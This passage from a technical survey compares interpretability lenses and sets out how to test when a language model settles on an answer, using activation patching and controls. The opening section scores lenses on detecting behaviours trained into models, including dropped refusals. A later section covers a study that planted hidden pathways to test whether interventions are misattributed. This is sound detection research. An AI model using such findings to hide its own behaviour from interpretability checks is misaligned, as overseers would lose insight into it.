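| "hate", all layers combined | 3 | 24 | 2 |
| Whale words, median over layers | 48 | 7 | 2.5 |
| Whale words, all layers combined | 28 | 43 | 1 |

The Jacobian lens had a better median rank than the logit lens in 10 of 12 settings ("hate" was one of the exceptions), but it rarely had a better combined rank. The combined rank is based on a score that sums 1 / (60 + rank) over 24 layers. A token ranked 11th in every layer scores 0.34, while one ranked first in a single layer and thousandth in the others scores about 0.04. The Jacobian lens ranked the same unrelated tokens highly in many layers, so their total scores exceeded those of the telltale words. The logit lens is therefore often the better choice for merging layers, even though the Jacobian lens is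 better for reading them one at a time.

The J++-lens beat the logit lens on the combined rank in all 12 settings. Its weights were trained on tasks with a known intermediate concept, which would give it an unfair advantage on similar tests, such as Anthropic's six prompt sets. This result is more convincing because it comes from a different task, finding hidden behaviors.

The researchers also trained control models on the same prompts with normal answers. The whale words and "hate" did not rank high in the controls. But refusal words such as "sorry" ranked just as high in one control as in the matching model, which had been trained to drop its refusals. Without the control, the high rank of those words would have looked like a successful detection.

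Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, found that the lens can matter less than how the model was trained. They used seven training methods to teach small OLMo and Gemma models harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. For each quirk, they adjusted training so that the models showed it about equally often. They then decoded the average change in hidden states and added up the probabilities of quirk-related words among the top 100 tokens.

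The two lenses gave similar results, but results varied widely between training methods. The lenses agree partly because the score takes the best of three layers, including the last, where the lenses are identical. To estimate noise, Szablewski and colleagues also scored each model's readings for the other quirks, and many of the logit lens's results were no better than these noise scores.

The tuned lens has had fewer independent tests. In an exploratory check on 100 yes-or-no questions, Chlenski and colleagues replaced the logit lens with a tuned lens and saw no sign that the switch changed their conclusions.

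### What a fair test needs

These studies suggest a procedure for comparing lenses on a new model:

1. Choose prompts that the model answers correctly and that require a known concept absent from both the prompt and the answer. For swaps, avoid pairs as closely related as France and Paris.
2. Fit the lenses on the exact model under test, with the same text and the same starting positions left out. Fix the layers and token positions in advance, and exclude the last layer.
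3. Score each lens by the rank of the concept, minus its score on concepts from other prompts. Print the top tokens too, since nine tokens shared by 60 prompts are easy to spot.
4. Measure agreement with the final distribution separately. Someone who wants to know what the model would output needs this measure, but it shouldn't decide which lens is best at finding concepts.
5. Swap the concept for another and check for the matching new answer. Compare this with swapping the answers directly, and with other edits of the same size.

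The comparison on Claude comes closest because it has known targets, separate measures for concepts and outputs, and swaps checked against the answers. But its recovery score doesn't subtract hits for unrelated concepts, so a lens that generally ranks content words above punctuation would have an advantage on every set.

Running the procedure on GPT-2 would show whether the Jacobian lens fails on that model altogether or only at prediction. But GPT-2 small may not be able to answer enough two-step questions to complete the first step. A model with a few billion parameters would be better for settling the disagreement, provided it can answer those questions and the logit lens also works well on it.

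## When a model settles on an answer

Researchers often conclude from layer-by-layer readings that a model settles on its answer at a particular layer. Different definitions of "settles" can give different layers for the same run, and most don't include a test of whether the answer could still change.

### Five definitions and five layers

Suppose an eight-layer model answers a multiple-choice question with "B". The two rank columns below are made-up logit lens readings at the end of the prompt. For the last column, researchers replace the hidden states of the question's tokens at one layer with those from a question whose answer is "C", then run the remaining layers.

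| Layer | Rank of "B" in the vocabulary | Rank of "B" among the options | Answer after the replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 850 | 2 | C |
| 2 | 300 | 1 | C |
| 3 | 90 | 4 | C |
| 4 | 6 | 2 | C |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | C |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | B |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | B |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | B |

Five reasonable definitions of the decision layer give five answers:

| Definition | Layer |
|---|---|
| First lead among the options | 2 |
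| Largest one-layer improvement in rank among the options | 4 |
| First lead in the whole vocabulary | 5 |
| First layer where replacing the question no longer changes the answer | 6 |
| Start of the lead in the whole vocabulary that lasts to the end | 7 |

The first layer where an option leads is often too early to mark when the model settles on it, because some option has to lead at every layer. If four early layers each rank four options at random, a given option, such as "B", will lead in at least one of them 68% of the time.

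Lioubashevski and colleagues use the lasting lead, which they call saturation. It ignores brief early leads. Every run has a lasting lead because the final answer leads at the last layer by definition, so finding the layer where it begins is not evidence that the model settled early. Only the definition based on replacing the question involves changing the computation.

### Collecting the options, then choosing

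Gupta and colleagues propose that models answer fixed-option questions in two phases. They gave models four worked examples followed by a new question from one of four tasks, including MMLU and a sentiment task with the answers "positive" and "negative". They used the tuned lens to track each option's average rank.

In Pythia-6.9B, the valid options usually reached the top ranks within the first half of the layers, but their order kept changing after that. On MMLU, the leading letter switched repeatedly, with some preference for "A" in the middle layers. On the sentiment task, "positive" led on average until the last layer, so a lead for "positive" at layer 20 is weak evidence about any particular review.

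Gupta and colleagues used activation patching to check this account without a lens. They took the hidden state at the end of a sentiment prompt and inserted it at the same layer of an MMLU prompt. The model still answered with a letter when they replaced the state in an early layer, but it answered "positive" or "negative" when they replaced it in a later one.

They compared the layer of this switch with the layer where the tuned lens first filled the top ranks with valid options, such as the four letters for MMLU. The two layers matched well in GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B and Llama2-7B, but not in Llama3-8B. In Llama3-8B, the lens ranked "neutral" among the top sentiment answers, although it wasn't an option, and sometimes showed a lowercase letter for MMLU. Both made the lens's estimate later.

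The experiment is good evidence that the end of the prompt carries the type of answer from a certain layer onward. It doesn't test when the model chooses among the answers, because the two prompts have different sets of options. Patching between two MMLU questions with different answers would test that. If the answer letter transferred only at later layers than the type of answer did, that would be causal evidence for the two phases.

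### Answers that take several tokens

The model runs through all its layers again for every token, so an answer of several tokens has no single decision layer. For three-token facts in Pythia-6.9B, the second and third tokens reached rank 1 at much lower layers than the first, probably because the preceding tokens were already in the text. For example, "City" is an obvious continuation of "New York", whatever the question was.

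Single-token answers reached rank 1 at about layer 15 in Pythia-6.9B, compared with about layer 25 for the first token of longer answers. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the model has to predict the rest of a long answer before it can produce the first token. However, the difference disappeared for facts the models got wrong. The two kinds of answer also come from different questions, so the facts with longer answers may be harder.

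They found a similar difference between types of words in ordinary text. At layer 10, the top token was about twice as likely to match the final output when that output was a function word or punctuation mark as when it was a noun, verb or adjective. This is probably partly because the tuned lens tends to rank common tokens first in early layers, and an early "the" will often happen to match the final output.

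When a model writes out its reasoning, its answer can also be read from its layers many tokens before it appears in the text. Zahedi and colleagues asked Gemma-3-4B-it 400 questions, told it to think step by step, and kept the 258 it got right. They checked whether the correct answer ranked first at any layer, for any token before the reasoning began. As a control, they did the same for a plausible wrong answer.

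| Type of question | Right answer, logit lens | Right answer, Jacobian lens | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact | 89% | 92% | 5% or less |
| Two linked facts | 39% | 43% | 5% or less |
| Several steps in a row | 53% | 63% | 5% or less |
| Putting objects in order | 7% | 5% | 16–20% |

For many factual questions, the model seems to have the answer before it writes any reasoning, but it appears to need the written steps for ordering puzzles. The researchers didn't change these early answers inside the model to see whether the final answer changed too, so the final answer may or may not depend on them.

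### The Hard Decision Layer

In *The Hard Decision Layer*, Aravindan and Kejriwal argue that each model has a fixed layer where it commits to an answer on multiple-choice questions. They read the option letters with the logit lens at the end of the prompt and averaged the rank of the option that the model finally chose. The hard decision layer is where this average falls most:

HDL = the layer ℓ with the largest value of r̄_(ℓ−1) − r̄_ℓ

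Here r̄_ℓ is the average rank at layer ℓ, between 1 and 4. (The paper prints the subtraction the other way round, which would find the largest rise, but its text and results use the fall.)

They tested four instruction-tuned models on 100 questions from each of four datasets. These are the results on QASC, a set of science questions that require combining facts:

| Model | Hard decision layer | Average rank, layer before → this layer | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Final accuracy |
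|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 25 of 36 | 2.31 → 1.04 | 0.31 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 of 32 | 2.35 → 1.42 | 0.28 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Granite-3.3-2B | 32 of 40 | 2.41 → 1.56 | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| Mistral-7B | 20 of 32 | 1.86 → 1.32 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.62 |

For Qwen, the final answer has an average rank of 1.04, with a standard deviation of 0.20. We would get these figures if the final answer already ranked first on 96 of the 100 questions and second on the other four. On CommonsenseQA, an easier dataset, the same calculation gives a final answer that already ranks first on 99 questions out of 100.

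The idea that a model settles on its answer at a single layer fits the other models less well. On three of the four datasets, Llama gains another 0.14 to 0.17 in accuracy after its hard decision layer. On SuperGPQA, which has graduate-level questions, the hard decision layer moves from 18 to 23, and accuracy then falls from 0.41 to 0.32 by the output. That fall could be due to chance, since there are only 100 questions.

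The accuracy columns, unlike the ranks, are also hard to interpret exactly. One table's caption describes them as averages over all the layers before or after the jump, while another describes them as accuracy just before the layer where the jump occurs and at that layer.

On QASC, the layer stayed at 25 for Qwen and 18 for Llama when the researchers fine-tuned the models, changed the number of options to three or five, or labeled the options with digits. Labeling them with Roman numerals didn't change the layer either, but it made the jump less decisive. Qwen's accuracy rose from 0.27 to 0.57 and then to 0.77 at the output, which means much of the improvement came after the jump. In free-form answers to math problems, Qwen's top token also tended to stabilize around layer 25, but less clearly.

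Every model has a hard decision layer under this definition, because any curve has a steepest fall. The average can also hide differences between questions. If the model settles on an answer at layer 18 for 60 questions, and the other 40 are spread over the next ten layers, the steepest fall is still at layer 18. A plot of the settling layer for each question would show whether it is the same for most of them.

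Most importantly, the paper has no causal evidence. It compares readings but never changes a hidden state to see whether the answer changes. Layer 25 might determine Qwen's answer, or earlier layers might determine it in a form that the logit lens misses, with layer 25 only turning it into a letter. Either possibility would explain why the answer appears at about the same layer whatever the subject of the questions.

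Aravindan and Kejriwal suggest that users could remove the layers after the hard decision layer, up to 44% of the layers in Llama, and keep competitive accuracy. But judging by their own readings, stopping Llama there would lower its accuracy on QASC from 0.74 to about 0.59. The suggestion is more plausible for Qwen, though its later layers could change how confident the model is in its answer.

### Information that never reaches the answer

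Some models seem to have the right answer partway through their layers and then give a wrong one. Datta and colleagues found this when they asked Llama, Qwen and Gemma models how often a letter occurs in a word. The right count was always 1, 2 or 3, and accuracy was close to the 33% that guessing would give. Qwen and Gemma models nearly always answered "1", while Llama models spread their answers about evenly.

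Linear probes could nevertheless read the right count from the hidden state at the word's last token, with over 80% accuracy at most layers on words they weren't trained on. They could do this whether or not the model went on to answer correctly. The probes were somewhat less accurate at the end of the prompt, where the model has to answer.

Datta and colleagues then used the logit lens to track the probability of the model's wrong answer minus that of the right one. In Qwen2.5-3B, the last attention layer widened this gap by about 9 percentage points and the last MLP by another 8. In LLaMA-3.2-3B, the last MLP widened it by about 7.5 points. They conclude that late layers suppress the right answer.

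That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The probes show that the count was available, but not that it was ever the model's leading answer. The researchers also plotted the gap only for questions the models got wrong, so the gap had to end above zero. As with "Paris" and "Rome", a gap in probability also widens when both tokens gain probability from the rest of the vocabulary, even if the odds between them stay the same.

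A simpler explanation for Qwen is that its last layers promote "1" on every question. That would look like suppression of the right answer when the count is 2 or 3, and like promotion of it when the count is 1. Repeating the analysis with logit differences, on right and wrong answers, would show whether the layers always favor "1" or suppress whichever answer is right.

There is some causal evidence that a late component can reduce a model's preference for the right answer, though the measured effect is small. When the researchers copied the output of one late attention head in Qwen2.5-3B from a normal run into a run with an altered prompt, the preference for the right answer fell by 10–15% of the gap between the runs. The study is better evidence that models can fail to use available information than that they choose an answer and later reverse it.

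*What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) reports that the logit lens shows rhyming words at layers 3 to 14 of Llama 3.2 1B, but the model doesn't reliably produce rhymes. In Gemma 2 2B, none of ten couplets rhymed when layers 22 to 25 were skipped. The late layers therefore matter even if a rhyming word is readable earlier, although skipping four layers could also damage the model's writing in general.

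### From "ahead" to "chosen"

Suppose a lens shows "A" ahead at layer 15. To conclude that the model chose "A" at layer 15, a researcher needs several further premises:

1. **The lead comes from the question.** Some layers favor "A" or "positive" regardless of the content. To test this, shuffle the options so that the same answer gets a different letter, and check whether the lead moves with it.
2. **The lead lasts.** As *PatchLens* points out, later layers may overwrite a token that ranks highest at layer 10. Count how often the leader at layer 15 is also the final answer, across many questions. A high rate makes the reading a good predictor, but doesn't establish that layer 15 makes the choice.
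3. **The model uses what the lens reads.** A word can be readable in a hidden state that the model doesn't use for the next step. Edit the reading and check whether the answer changes as expected.
4. **The rest of the prompt can no longer change the answer.** Even if "A" leads at the end of the prompt, later attention layers can still bring in information from the question. Replace the question's hidden states after layer 15 with those from a question with another answer. If the model still answers "A", this premise holds.
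5. **The choice wasn't there earlier.** The lens may detect it late. Copy the final token's hidden state from layer 12 into another question at the same layer. If "A" comes out, layer 12 already carried enough to determine the answer.

The edit for the third premise needs care, because changing the output is easy. Zahedi and colleagues added the logit lens direction for an arbitrary answer to the last token's hidden state in Gemma-3-4B-it, scaled to the same norm as the hidden state. From about layer 7 onward, that answer became the top prediction at least 90% of the time. The added vector stayed in the running sum until the output, so this result doesn't show that the model was choosing between answers at layer 7.

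Swapping an intermediate concept is more informative because the model still has to work out the new answer. In the Dallas question, swapping "Texas" for "California" at the city's token made the model answer "Sacramento". The same swap at the last token made it answer "California", so the swap changed the output without changing the calculation of the capital.

### Activation patching step by step

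Activation patching tests the premises about what affects the answer by copying hidden states between runs:

1. Write two prompts that differ in one detail and have different answers. For example, ask for the capital of the state containing Dallas, then the same for Oakland. The prompts must line up token by token.
2. Run both prompts and save their hidden states at every layer and position.
3. Run the Dallas prompt again, but replace one hidden state with the Oakland prompt's state from the same layer and position. The model computes everything after that as usual.
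4. Measure how far the output moves from "Austin" towards "Sacramento", preferably with a logit difference.
5. Repeat for the other layers and positions.

The usual score is the share of the gap between the two runs that the patch closes:

share transferred = (d_patched − d_Dallas) / (d_Oakland − d_Dallas)

where d is the logit of "Sacramento" minus the logit of "Austin".

One easy control is to replace a state with itself, which should change nothing. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) uses this check in a study of instructions to avoid a particular word. Another easy control is to copy in a state from an unrelated prompt, which shows how much of the effect comes from disruption.

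The result depends on the token's position as well as the layer. In Gemma-3-4B-it, copying the city token's state from the Oakland prompt changed the answer up to layer 24 and had no effect from layer 25 onward. Copying the last token's state had no effect up to layer 24 but changed the answer from layer 25 onward. Between these layers, the information that determines the answer moves from the city token to the end of the prompt. Zahedi and colleagues call this move the handoff.

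The model may settle on an answer later than the handoff. Edits to the city's hidden state stop working after the handoff, but the model may still need several layers at the last token to produce "Austin". The layer where the handoff happens also varies with the type of question. In prompts that asked for a country's capital, copying the country's hidden state stopped working after layer 21.

At the last position, patching in the whole hidden state from another prompt always transfers that prompt's answer if done after the last layer, because that state fully determines the output. The useful measurement at this position is therefore the earliest layer where the transfer succeeds.

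*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) reports a well-controlled test of a model trained to play a board game. The researchers used 100 pairs of similar boards with different best moves and copied the hidden state at the answer position from one board's run into the other's. With the patch at layer 25 of 28, the model chose the source board's best move in 66 cases, compared with 10 without a patch and 12 with a state from a random board. The same patch at layers 13, 17 and 21 had no effect. Some success near the top layer is unavoidable, so the failures at earlier layers are more informative. They suggest that the answer position doesn't yet contain the move at layer 21.

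### When patching finds no decision layer

Patching doesn't always single out a layer. In *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026), patching one layer at a time had an average effect near zero throughout LLaMA-2 13B, but restored about 100% of the effect at every depth in StableLM-2 1.6B. The near-zero effects could mean that the model spreads the information over many states, so replacing one isn't enough. Patching several layers or positions together would test that.

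Patching and lens readings can also point to different layers because they measure different things. In *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* (2026), a study of how models cope with altered inputs, copying in states from the normal run worked best at layers 1–8 of Phi-3.5, but the signs of failure became clear only in late layers. These results are compatible because an early error may not show in the output scores until many layers later.

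*Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) compared lens scores with the effects of adding information at different layers of LLaMA-3 models. Additions had the greatest effect at an intermediate layer. Trained lens scores peaked at or near that layer, while logit lens scores kept rising to the last layer. A high logit lens score is therefore a poor guide to where an edit will have the most influence.

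Eliasof measured an even larger separation in Qwen2.5-7B. Readings of the answer were most accurate about 74% of the way through the layers, but copying the hidden states of a replacement option into the original run could already change which option the model preferred at about 11%. In the models and tasks tested, the replacement became the top choice in about one in ten cases.

The depth of the patch can also affect comparisons between models. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026) compared a Llama model with an OLMo model on a patching score. The difference between their scores fell from 1.03 to 0.26 when the researchers moved the patch to layer 12, before Llama had settled on an answer. They recommend reporting the patch's depth relative to the point where each model settles on an answer.

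### States the model would never produce

A patch may create a hidden state that never occurs in normal use. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, illustrate this with patches that replace only part of a state. If normal states lie within a distance of 1 from (0, 0), then (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both normal. But a patch that takes the first entry from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) produces (1, 1), which is at a distance of 1.41. The researchers found unusual states with three common methods that change part of a hidden state or reconstruct it.

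Such states are harmless if the difference doesn't affect the later layers. But if they activate a pathway that the model doesn't use on real prompts, the patch can produce the expected answer through that pathway and give a misleading picture of how the model normally works. Copying an entire hidden state avoids mixing parts of two vectors, but doesn't remove the problem. The last token's state from the Oakland prompt is normal on its own, but the model never produces it alongside the hidden states of a question about Dallas.

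Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how serious the danger is by planting hidden pathways in four models. The pathways stayed inactive on every normal test prompt, so they didn't change the models' answers, but some interventions activated them. The tests included a method that trains a direction for swapping information between prompts. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", when the planted pathways were of an easily detectable kind, 81–100% of that method's successes came mostly through them.

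On the same task, a patched state's distance from the nearest natural state was worse than chance at identifying successes that relied on a planted pathway. Limiting later neurons to their normal range of activity and checking whether the answer stayed the same worked better, but this test was unreliable when the pathway consisted of an unusual combination of individually normal values.

In the unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one test on subject–verb agreement. That test was designed to find wrong routes, using trained swaps that couldn't use the directions known to carry the relevant information. The risk therefore seems greater when researchers search for an edit that works than when they copy states between closely matched prompts.

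A result is harder to attribute to an unnatural pathway when several kinds of intervention support it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends combining patching with removal of the same component, new sets of prompts, and patches of unrelated states. If a model settles on its answer at layer 15, copying the state at that layer should transfer the answer, removing the relevant part should weaken it, and both results should hold on questions that weren't used to choose the layer.
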